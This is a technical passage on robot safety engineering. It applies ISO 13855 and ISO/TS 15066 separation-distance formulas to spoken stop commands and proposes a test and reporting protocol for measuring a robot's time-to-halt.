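In a traditional robot cell, a light curtain outside the robot's reach stops the robot before anyone gets within range. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) explains that the ISO 13855 formula of the time had to be changed to include the robot's speed and dimensions for robots that keep moving while people are inside their working area. The paper's prototype tracked people with laser scanners, kept recalculating the minimum distance, and paused the robot whenever someone was closer than that.

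In 2016 a version of this formula appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap allowed between a person and any moving part of the robot that could hurt them. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues, 2021) expresses the first terms in terms of speeds and times. In the table, v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the robot's reaction time and T_s its stopping time.

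| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Nearest term in ISO 13855 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | v_h·(T_r + T_s) | K × T |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | v_r·T_r | Part of S_M |
| S_s | The robot's braking distance | Measured, or v_r·T_s/2 at constant deceleration | Part of S_M |
| C | How far part of the body can get into the sensor's field before detection | Depends on the sensor | D_DS |
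| Z_d and Z_r | Uncertainty about where the person and the robot are | Depends on the sensors | Part of Z |

For a spoken stop, T_r would be t_hear + t_interpret + t_queue, and T_s would be t_brake.

The formula has more force than it did in 2016 because, according to Hartmann and colleagues, it is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for industrial robot applications. That standard still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which did not yet include the S_M calculation.

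*Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) applies the formula to a KUKA LBR iiwa arm that a camera system stops when a person comes too close. The arm moved at up to 1 m/s, took 0.1 s to react and needed 0.43 s to stop.

- S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.43) = 0.85 m
- S_r = 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m
- S_s = 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.22 m

The total is 1.17 m, and nearly three-quarters of it is the distance the person walks. The researchers used half the arm's top speed for S_s because the arm slows as it brakes. With the full speed, S_p would be 1.38 m. They acknowledge that using half the speed departs slightly from the specification's very cautious approach. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* makes the same simplification. The distance also depends on where the system measures from. When Svarny and colleagues measured from the arm's base instead of its moving parts, they had to add the arm's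 0.8 m reach.

Escaida Navarro and colleagues calculate a much smaller distance for a UR10e arm, 0.236 m before adding the sensor terms. They assume a speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a braking distance of 50 mm. These values are inconsistent at constant deceleration, because an arm that slows from 5 m/s to a stop in 100 ms travels 250 mm. To meet both stopping limits, the arm would have to move at about 1 m/s, and S_p would then be about 0.22 m. The example still shows how short the distance can be when almost nothing delays the stop.

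### How much room a spoken stop needs

The table applies the K × T term to stops from earlier sections. Braking begins 0.5 s after the start of the word on the fast route and 4.3 s after it on the slow route. The warehouse robot takes another 0.5 s to brake from 1 m/s. The table adds 0.4 s for the two robots whose developers timed the stop from the end of the word.

| Stop | Time | Distance a person walks |
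|---|---|---|
| KUKA arm, stopped by a camera system (Svarny and colleagues) | 0.53 s | 0.85 m |
| Wheelchair arm, stop-word detector (Xiao and Cossovich) | 0.61 s | 0.98 m |
| Warehouse robot, fast route | 1.0 s | 1.6 m |
| Wheeled four-legged robot, Whisper Base (Ding, Wang and colleagues) | 1.72 s | 2.8 m |
| Warehouse robot, slow route | 4.8 s | 7.7 m |

The times for the wheelchair arm and the four-legged robot are based on medians, so about half of their stops would need more room than the table gives.

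The robot's own movement adds to this distance. At 1 m/s, the warehouse robot travels 0.75 m with the fast route and 4.55 m with the slow one, for totals of 2.35 m and 12.2 m. If the person also needs 0.4 s to react before speaking, the gap shrinks by another metre. The fast route then needs 3.4 m and the slow route 13.3 m, which is longer than many rooms.

These totals may be too cautious for the person who says "stop", who has seen the robot and will probably stand still. But the full S_h applies if a worker shouts because the robot is heading for a colleague who is walking backwards with a pallet, since the colleague keeps moving.

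### Speed limits for a robot approaching a person

If the person does stand still, the calculation can run in the other direction and give the highest speed at which the robot stops in time. Let D be the distance between them when the danger appears, t the delay before the robot starts to brake, and a its deceleration. The robot stops just short of the person if v·t + v²/(2a) = D, and solving this for the speed gives

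v = a·(√(t² + 2D/a) − t)

The delays in the table start when the danger appears, so those that depend on a person include 0.4 s for that person to react. The robot brakes at 2 m/s².

| What stops the robot | Delay before braking | Speed limit at 1 m | Speed limit at 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor, with nobody having to react | 0.1 s | 1.8 m/s | 3.3 m/s |
| A button, with a hand already on it | 0.5 s | 1.2 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
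| A spoken stop on the fast route | 0.9 s | 0.89 m/s | 2.1 m/s |
| A button 3 m away | 2.4 s | 0.40 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| A spoken stop sent as text to a VLA policy | 2.5 s | 0.39 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| A spoken stop on the slow route | 4.7 s | 0.21 m/s | 0.62 m/s |

The 2.5 s row adds 1.75 s for Whisper Base, including the time to say "stop" and the wait for silence, and 0.37 s for the next action chunk. This figure holds only if the policy follows the command, which current policies often fail to do.

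When the delay is short, the speed limit depends mainly on the brakes. Even with no delay, this robot could not exceed 2 m/s and still stop within 1 m. As the delay grows, the limit approaches D/t and the brakes hardly matter. On the slow route, brakes that stopped the robot instantly would raise the limit for stopping within 1 m only from 0.210 to 0.213 m/s.

If the robot misses the first "stop" and the person repeats it a second later, the delay on the fast route grows from 0.9 to 1.9 s. For the robot to still stop in time, the speed limit at 1 m has to fall from 0.89 to 0.49 m/s.

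A developer can use these limits only if the robot has some way of knowing that the person is standing still. Both ISO/TS 15066 and the prototype that Szabo and colleagues built allow a system to use the person's measured speed, but a microphone does not measure it. Without such a measurement, v_h has to be 1.6 m/s, and the condition becomes

K·(t + v/a) + v·t + v²/(2a) = D

A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1 m in 0.625 s. If the delay before braking is longer than that, they reach the robot while it is still moving. Both spoken routes have longer delays, so no speed limit can prevent this at 1 m. At 3 m, the speed limit for the fast route is 0.82 m/s instead of 2.1 m/s, and no limit is low enough for the slow route.

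### An earlier speed limit based on human reactions

Engineers have previously set robot speed limits by how quickly a person can stop the machine. One limit, 14 cm/s, came from the stop-button experiment that Helander and colleagues cite, in which a robot arm moved towards participants who had pressed a button to make it rise. The participants' average time to press the stop button, plus two standard deviations, was 1.42 s, and an arm moving at 14 cm/s travels 19.8 cm in that time. The experimenters expected a worker programming the robot to keep their face 20 to 30 cm from it, so the arm should stop before hitting them.

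A Japanese safety association adopted this speed as its limit. The American and international standards of the time allowed 25 cm/s, a figure that Helander and colleagues call "clearly arbitrary". According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 robot standard still uses the same figure, 250 mm/s, as the maximum for its reduced-speed function.

The same method gives lower speed limits for a spoken stop. If people take as long to start speaking as they took to press the button, the fast route adds 0.5 s to the 1.42 s and the slow route adds 4.3 s. To stay within 20 cm of travel, the arm could move at no more than about 10 cm/s on the fast route and 3.5 cm/s on the slow one, even ignoring the distance it travels while braking.

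Slowing a robot down also makes its movements harder to notice. Helander and colleagues asked nine men to press a button when a robot arm overshot its usual turning point. At 15 cm/s, they took about 0.40 s to react and the arm overshot by 6 cm. At 45 cm/s, they took 0.25 s and it overshot by 10.9 cm. The lower speed reduced the overshoot, but by less than it would have if reaction time had stayed the same. The men were expecting the overshoot, so a surprised worker would probably take longer.

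### Why the formulas do not fit a voice command

ISO 13855 covers light curtains, scanners, camera-based detectors, pressure-sensitive mats and floors, guards with switches, and controls that a person has to operate by hand or foot. It does not cover voice commands, which would be hard to add because S is measured from the place where a person sets off the device. An installer can put a light curtain 1.2 m from a robot and know that anyone who crosses it is at least that far away, but a person can say "stop" at any distance, including when the robot is already touching them.

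The hand and foot controls also depend on what a person does, but they are not a clear precedent for a spoken "stop". Some of them let the machine run only while the person keeps pressing, so a distracted person who lets go stops it. The spoken command comes only after someone notices the danger, and T does not include the time this takes.

T also has to be a maximum, which is known for some parts of the delay after a spoken stop. Manufacturers specify response times for safety controllers, and the longest wait for a new action chunk can be calculated from the chunk's length and the policy's inference delay, if that delay has a limit. A manufacturer's figure can also allow for a fault. For example, Epson specifies an extra 0.5 s for a single failure, which adds 0.8 m to S at walking speed.

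A language model in the cloud has no such limit. An estimated one in 20 of the Gemini queries that Baumann and colleagues timed takes more than 22 s (see the section on language models). A person can walk 35 m in 22 s, and some replies will take longer than that.

Measuring the slowest case doesn't fully solve the problem, even when the software runs locally. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) timed a system in which neural networks find people in camera images so that a robot can slow down near them. They tested each network for 300 s and used the longest delay in the S_p formula. The delay was longest when the signal came just after the camera had captured an image, because the software then had to repeat most of its steps. A "stop" that arrives just after a policy has started computing a chunk has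 the same problem.

Bricher and Müller say that their longest delay is an estimate and that their system is neither certified nor ready for use. Safety standards for control systems require the worst-case time for every component, accounting for communication delays and hardware faults. Five minutes of testing cannot establish those times.

A developer can cap part of the delay with a timeout. For example, the robot could halt whenever the language model has not answered within 0.5 s of receiving any speech. This would limit t_interpret, but the robot would also stop needlessly whenever the model was slow to answer other speech. The timer starts only if the recogniser outputs something, so if it misses the word "stop" altogether, the robot keeps moving until someone tries again.

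ISO 13855 does not consider running, jumping or falling, and it applies to the protection of people aged 14 and over. Both limits exclude the case where a parent shouts "stop" because a toddler is running towards a household robot. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 3 m during a one-second stop, nearly twice the 1.6 m that the formula gives.

The robot standard, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), is narrower still. It excludes household robots, service robots that deal with the public, and aids for people with physical impairments, so it does not cover the wheelchair arm. It also excludes the hazards of driving when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, so it does not cover the warehouse robot's driving, though it could still cover the movements of the robot's arm.

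### What the calculation is good for

A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m during each second of delay, whether a light curtain or a spoken command triggers the stop. Because the calculation makes the same assumptions about the person for every design, its results can be compared across designs.

When the warehouse robot drives at 1 m/s towards someone who is walking towards it, removing a 0.8 s silence timer leaves about 2.1 m more space between them when the robot halts (1.28 m from the person's walking and 0.8 m from the robot's travel). Doubling the braking deceleration from 2 to 4 m/s² shortens the stop by 0.25 s, which adds about 0.5 m (0.4 m from walking and 0.125 m from travel). A developer who knew only the 0.8 s saving might not realise how much more room removing the timer gives people than better brakes would.

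The calculation can also rule out a design. The slow route needs more than 12 m even when the robot hears the word the first time and the person reacts instantly. In a 5 m room, designers cannot rely on a spoken stop on that route to protect someone walking towards the robot, and they can reject it without further testing.

A good result is much weaker evidence that a robot is safe. At 0.89 m/s, a robot on the fast route should stop within 1 m of where it was when the danger appeared. If it misses the first "stop" and responds to a second one a second later, it travels 1.9 m. With a miss rate of 5%, a robot that meets its calculated limit would still reach a person standing 1 m away in about one emergency in 20. The calculated distance also doesn't protect someone who never speaks because they have their back to the robot.

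Labelling such a result "calculated stopping distance for a spoken command" and listing the assumed delay, speed and reaction time beside it would let readers compare robots. Calling it a "separation distance", or describing the robot as complying with ISO 13855, would mislead them by implying that a safety function stops the robot.

A speed limit is safer if it does not depend on anyone speaking. Svarny and colleagues calculated that their arm, carrying no load, could touch a person's chest at up to 0.50 m/s without exceeding the pressure limit in ISO/TS 15066. They slowed it to 0.42 m/s when anyone came near and stopped it if the person's head came too close, because the specification does not allow such contact with the head. If a developer added a spoken stop to an arm like this, those protections would still work when the robot missed the word.

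## Measuring and reporting time-to-halt

No published test appears to time a robot from the first sound of "stop" until the robot is at rest. Existing tests each cover part of that interval, and much of the procedure for a full test can be based on them.

### What existing tests measure

Robot makers measure braking, as in Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*. Testers moved one axis at a time and sent the stop signal halfway through its range, when it was moving fastest. They repeated this at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, payload and arm extension. These conditions follow Annex B of ISO 10218-1:2011, the industrial robot standard at the time. The current edition, ISO (2025), covers stopping measurements in Annex H, which is binding.

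Robot makers apply the method differently. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* uses all three levels for category 1 stops but only the maximum for category 0. It describes its results as worst cases. Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop* gives averages from tests and simulations for category 0, so many stops may take longer than the published figure.

COVR's *Maintain safe distance* (2021), a test protocol from a European robot-safety project, checks that an arm keeps its distance from people. It requires a separate device to measure braking distance and stopping time, so the tester does not have to rely on the robot's own data. According to Pilz, a tester measuring the overall system response time T for ISO 13855 must use the highest of ten results.

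Software developers usually time computation instead. In *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation*, they timed a speech recogniser and calls to a language model. Their recognition test used 20 commands, spoken in silence into a laptop's microphone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveVLN*, went further with a humanoid that follows navigation instructions. The robot's computer recorded when it:

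1. sent a camera image to the server
2. received the reply
3. ran out of queued actions
4. started the first new action
5. finished that action.

The gap between the third and fourth times is how long the robot had nothing to do. All five times come from the robot's own clock, so a difference between its clock and the server's does not affect them. But the instruction stayed the same throughout each run, and nobody told the robot to stop.

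| Test | Clock starts | Clock stops | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doosan Robotics | Stop signal | All joints have stopped | Not given |
| ISO 13855 | Sensing function is triggered | Risk is low enough, even if parts still move | 10 |
| Wang and colleagues | Robot sends an image | Robot finishes its first new action | 40 per system |
| Dong and colleagues, speech only | Interruption begins | Model stops speaking | Varies |
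| Xiao and Cossovich | End of "stop" | Last joint motion | 20 |
| Ding and colleagues, first experiment | End of the stop command | Verified standstill | 50 |
| Ding and colleagues, second experiment | Cue to stop the robot | Verified standstill | 50 |

The last three rows come closest to a full test. Both teams could have measured the time-to-halt by adding one timestamp at the start of the word.

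### Seven timestamps

A loudspeaker can play recorded stop words while the robot carries out an ordinary task. The tester then records seven events.

| Event | Where to find it | Term that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| Onset of the word | Microphone beside the loudspeaker | None (the clock starts) |
| End of the word | The same microphone | None |
| Recognition | Log of the recogniser or detector | t_hear |
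| Decision to stop | Log of the program that interprets the word | t_interpret |
| Stop signal | Controller's log or stop input | t_queue |
| First deceleration | Joint sensors, camera or motion tracker | None |
| Standstill | Joint sensors, camera or motion tracker | t_brake |

With a stop-word detector, recognition and the decision to stop may be the same event. If there is no stop signal, the tester records the first command that slows the robot instead.

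Playing a recorded "stop" makes the onset of the word easier to find. Motor noise can drown out the quiet hiss at the start of "stop", but a tester can mark it once in the clean recording. Software can then find where that recording best matches the sound captured during each trial. The logged time of the play command is less reliable because the computer buffers the sound before sending it to the loudspeaker.

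Nobody should stand in the robot's path during the test. Szabo and colleagues pushed a mannequin on a rolling platform towards their robot instead.

A software log cannot replace a measurement of the robot's movement. In *CoEvolve* (2026), two humanoids carried a load together, and a program sent a stop command after the load had moved 0.19 m. The robots' software accepted the command within about 15 ms, but the load moved another 0.47 m. This was a single trial and the cause is unclear, but a test that ended when the software accepted the command would have missed nearly all of the stopping distance.

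### When a robot counts as at rest

Sensor readings fluctuate even when a robot is still, so the test needs a speed below which the robot counts as stopped. One reasonable choice is 0.5° per second for each joint and for the base's rotation, and 5 mm/s for the base's travel. At a reach of 0.8 m, a joint turning at 0.5° per second moves the end of the arm at 7 mm/s. A base braking at 2 m/s² falls below 5 mm/s only 2.5 ms before it stops, so the threshold adds almost no error.

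The tester should first record the robot standing still. If sensor noise or the swaying of a legged robot exceeds the threshold, the tester should raise the threshold and report the new value.

The robot must also stay below the threshold for a set holding time. One navigation system that Wang and colleagues tested paused about nine times per run, for 1.09 s on average, while it waited for new actions. With a holding time of 1 s, many of these pauses would look like successful stops.

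The holding time should therefore be longer than any pause in normal operation. It should also exceed the slowest reply from the language model, because a late reply could set the robot moving again. Five seconds may be enough for fast software on the robot, while a cloud model may need 30 seconds or more.

The clock stops at the start of the holding time. If the robot moves again before the holding time ends, that pause does not count and the clock keeps running.

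Two measurement errors can shift the apparent moment of standstill:

- **Smoothing.** If software averages the latest five speed readings at 50 Hz, the result lags by 40 ms. Averaging equally many readings before and after each moment, once the trial is over, avoids this lag.
- **Sliding wheels.** A locked wheel can slide on a slippery floor while its sensor reads zero, so a mobile robot needs an external camera or tracker.

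A camera that cannot detect movements smaller than 1 cm would register standstill 0.1 s early for a robot braking at 2 m/s², because the robot takes that long to cover its last centimetre.

Stopping distance also needs a clear definition. Here it means the length of the path the gripper travels after the new instruction. In the simulated "remain still" test in *DeRail*, the gripper travelled 41 cm on average in the 100 steps after that instruction but ended only 23 cm from where it had been. A report should also give the farthest point the gripper reached, because that matters most to a person standing nearby and neither figure shows it.

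### Putting sound and movement on one clock

The simplest solution is a multichannel recorder, with one channel for a microphone beside the loudspeaker and another for an accelerometer fixed to the robot. The channels share a clock, so the tester can directly read the time from the word to the first deceleration. An accelerometer shows standstill less reliably, because it reads about the same at rest as at a steady speed. The tester still needs joint sensors or a camera for that, and has to align their data with the sound.

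**Joint sensors.** Computers can compare clocks by exchanging messages over a network. They must repeat the comparison because clocks drift apart. *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) reports the clock differences between the stations controlling two humanoids. *RoboCap* (2026) gives a limit for its recording device's clock drift.

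*UMI-Live for In-The-Wild Bimanual Robotics Data Collection* (2026) excludes recordings when the estimated difference between two devices' clocks exceeds 5 ms. This is sensible for collecting training data but risky for a stop test. A network fault that disturbs the clocks may also delay the stop, so excluding the trial could remove one of the slowest results. Sending the clock messages over a separate cable avoids the problem.

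A shared physical event can also align two recordings. In *Workhorse* (2026), a person wearing motion trackers claps three times, and software matches the hand movements to the claps in a camera's audio. A robot could tap a hard surface three times instead. Joint sensors that report 50 times a second would time each tap to within about 20 ms.

The sound and pictures in a camera's recording may not line up. *RocSync* (2025) found errors of more than one frame when it aligned cameras by their sound, probably because cameras process sound and pictures separately. *Kinematic Interface for the Wild* (2026) got much smaller errors by first measuring the fixed offset of each type of camera.

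Video can also reach the computer late. *FELT* (2026) measured this delay with QR codes. *Hoi!* (2025) describes such a method, in which each camera films a screen showing a QR code that gives the current time and changes 25 times a second. Comparing the code's time with the video's timestamp gives the offset, and most of the remaining error comes from the gaps between frames.

*SyncHeC* (2026) matched camera images to the moment when joint data showed that the robot had begun to move. The table shows how far a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel during each error.

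| Source of the error | Size | Travel at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Network clocks, two humanoid stations | 2.1 ms median, 46 ms at most | Up to 4.6 cm |
| Clock drift (*RoboCap*) | Up to about 6.5 ms per hour | 0.7 cm after an hour |
| Camera sound, uncorrected (*RocSync*) | More than one frame, or 33 ms at 30 frames a second | More than 3.3 cm |
| Camera sound, corrected (*Kinematic Interface for the Wild*) | 1.9 to 4.7 ms | Up to 0.5 cm |
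| Video delay, uncorrected (*FELT*) | 315 ms | 32 cm |
| Camera matched to joint data (*SyncHeC*) | 1.5 ms | 0.2 cm |

An error of 10 ms hardly matters for a time-to-halt of one second, but it is half of a 20 ms stage, such as t_queue after a program cancels the queued movements.

### Testing a robot without access to its software

A tester who cannot read the robot's logs can still use its stopping position to work out the delay before braking. Szabo and colleagues did this with a robot arm on a rail. They ran it at speeds of up to 2 m/s, triggered the stop at a fixed point with a light-beam sensor that responds in 0.3 ms, and recorded where the robot came to rest. They inferred a reaction time of 0.113 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s² from the stopping positions. When they repeated the test with laser scanners that detect people, the scanners and their software added 0.251 s.

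For a spoken stop, the beam sensor would start the loudspeaker as the robot drove past. Dividing the stopping distance formula by the speed gives

d/v = t_delay + v/(2a)

Plotting d/v against speed gives a straight line whose value at zero speed is t_delay, the delay before braking. For example, if the robot travels 1.25 m after the onset of the word at 1 m/s and 3 m at 2 m/s, d/v is 1.25 s and 1.5 s. Extending the line through these points to zero speed gives a delay of 1.0 s.

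This gives only an average delay. But once the tester knows the braking distance d_brake at a given speed, each trial gives its own delay:

t_delay = (d − d_brake)/v

At 1 m/s, an error of 1 cm in the stopping position changes the result by only 10 ms. The method works only if the robot keeps a steady speed until it brakes, so it suits a robot driving down an aisle better than an arm reaching for a cup.

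### What to vary

A robot that stops quickly in a quiet laboratory may take much longer to stop in everyday use. The settings below are suggestions, and a test should also cover the worst conditions the robot is expected to operate in.

| Condition | Suggested settings | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, payload and reach | 33%, 66% and 100%, with several joints moving at once | Braking |
| Moment of the command | Random within an action chunk | Queued movements |
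| Noise | Quiet, normal and loudest expected, including other voices | Recognition |
| Distance from the robot | 1, 3 and 10 m, including from behind | Recognition |
| Speaker | At least ten people with different accents, speaking and shouting | Recognition |
| Network | Normal, congested and disconnected | Recognition and interpretation |
| Robot's activity | Idle software, talking, and computing an earlier request | Recognition and interpretation |
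| Time since the robot started | A few minutes and several hours | Interpretation |

Giving the "stop" command on a fixed schedule can hide the effect of action chunks. If a robot starts a new chunk every 0.5 s and the loudspeaker always plays "stop" 3 s after the task begins, every command arrives at the same point in a chunk. The test might then record only the shortest or only the longest wait. A random delay before each command prevents this.

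The time since the robot started can affect time-to-halt because the language model may have to process a growing history. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured how long several language models took to handle commands for a humanoid. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5 that did not reuse earlier computation, the median rose from 17.6 s early in the session to 85.0 s late in it, an increase that a five-minute demonstration would not have shown.

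Ten speakers and three settings each for speed, payload, reach, noise, distance, network and activity give 21,870 combinations, so testing them all is impractical. A tester can instead choose the speaker and settings for each trial at random. In 300 trials, each speed would come up about 100 times and each speaker about 30 times.

Randomly chosen trials rarely combine all the worst settings, so a second set of trials should use them together: the fastest speed, the heaviest load, the loudest noise and a busy language model. The tester should report the two sets separately, because combined figures would depend on how many difficult trials were included.

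Some trials should have no stop word, to measure how often the robot pauses or finishes its task by itself, which could be mistaken for a successful stop. Ding and colleagues did not count a stop as successful if the robot had simply completed its routine.

### Slow stops and missed words

A report should give the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles and the maximum. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of stops finish. The median alone can favour a system that is much slower in bad cases. Of two older cloud models in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, GPT-4o mini had the lower median time per command (4.4 s, against 5.9 s for Gemini 2.5 Flash) but the higher 95th percentile (13.0 s, against 8.5 s).

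A trial in which the robot misses the word "stop" has no time-to-halt, but the tester should still include it in the results. The tester can set a time limit, such as 30 s, and rank every trial that exceeds it as slower than all successful stops. Dropping these trials would make a robot with many misses look as good as one with none.

Counting the trials in which the robot failed to stop can change the result considerably. Ding and colleagues' second experiment had 3 such failures in 50 trials. Including them would hardly change the median, but the 95th percentile would be "did not stop".

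In the *DeRail* test, the researchers told the robot to stay where it was, giving the instruction at five different moments in each of ten tasks. The gripper ended at least 10 cm away in all 50 trials. A report on such a policy should list 50 failures and give no median time-to-halt.

It also helps to separate speech-recognition failures from later ones. In Ding and colleagues' first experiment, the recogniser identified the stop command in 49 of 50 trials, but the robot stopped in only 48. A better recogniser could have prevented only one of the two failures.

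### How many trials are enough

If a robot fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no failures is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. The same reasoning gives the chance that a test includes at least one of the slowest stops.

| Trials | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures (95% confidence) | Chance of including one of the slowest 5% | Chance of including one of the slowest 1% |
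|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 79% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 99% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

VITA-E's 30 successful emergency stops are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. The uncertainty is larger when a test includes failures. For example, two failures in 50 trials (4%) are compatible with a true rate of about 12%.

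The highest-of-ten rule works well for a machine whose brakes take nearly the same time at every stop. It is much less reliable for a spoken command, where a few stops may take several times as long as the rest. In 60% of ten-trial tests, none of the trials is among the slowest 5% of stops, so the longest measured time is below the true 95th percentile.

With 300 trials, the estimated 99th percentile still depends on the few slowest results. The longest measured delay is useful here because it has a 95% chance of exceeding the true 99th percentile. A longer test will usually include a slower stop, so this maximum is not an upper limit on the delay.

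At one trial a minute, 300 trials take five hours. This is feasible if a program runs the test, as in Fabian and colleagues' 5,000 trials of a wireless emergency stop.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which they are not if a few people provide all the recordings. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* tested 30 commands with each of three speakers. Average recognition accuracy was 97.9%, but with only three people the 95% confidence interval ran from 91.9% to 100%. Three hundred recordings from one person would be weak evidence about anyone else, so a report should include the worst speaker's result as well as the overall figures.

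The time-to-halt also needs to be measured as a whole. Adding the 95th percentiles of the four stages usually overstates the 95th percentile of the total, because the stages are rarely all slow at once. Assuming that the stages vary independently understates it if one cause, such as a failing network, slows several of them together.

### A proposed reporting table

The table below is a proposal assembled from these tests, not an accepted standard. The last column lists tests that include something similar, though often for only part of the interval.

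| Item | What to report | Similar practice |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and software | Models, versions, where each program runs, and test dates | None of these tests in full |
| Route and type of stop | Language model, VLA policy or stop-word detector, and the stop category | Doosan Robotics, for the stop category |
| Time-to-halt | Median, 95th and 99th percentiles and maximum, from the onset of the word, with misses counted as failures | *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, for the median and 95th percentile |
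| Standstill | Speed thresholds for the joints and base, and the holding time | None of these tests in full |
| Stopping distance | The same four figures for path length, plus the farthest point reached | *DeRail*, for path length |
| Stages | Median and 95th percentile of t_hear, t_interpret, t_queue and t_brake | Wang and colleagues, for computing and waiting times |
| Failures | Number of failures and trials, the time limit, the upper 95% confidence limit, and missed words listed separately | Ding and colleagues, for failures and recognition |
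| False accepts | Needless stops per hour at the same detector settings | Tests of wake-word detectors |
| Movement | Speed, payload, reach, floor and slope | Epson, for speed, payload and reach |
| Sound | Stop words, languages, number of speakers, distance, noise level, and the worst speaker's result | *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, for the number of speakers |
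| Computing conditions | Network quality, the robot's activity, and time since it started | Wang and colleagues, for network quality |
| Worst conditions | The settings used and a separate set of results | Doosan Robotics, for braking |
| Timing error | How the tester aligned the clocks, and the largest error found | *SyncHeC* |
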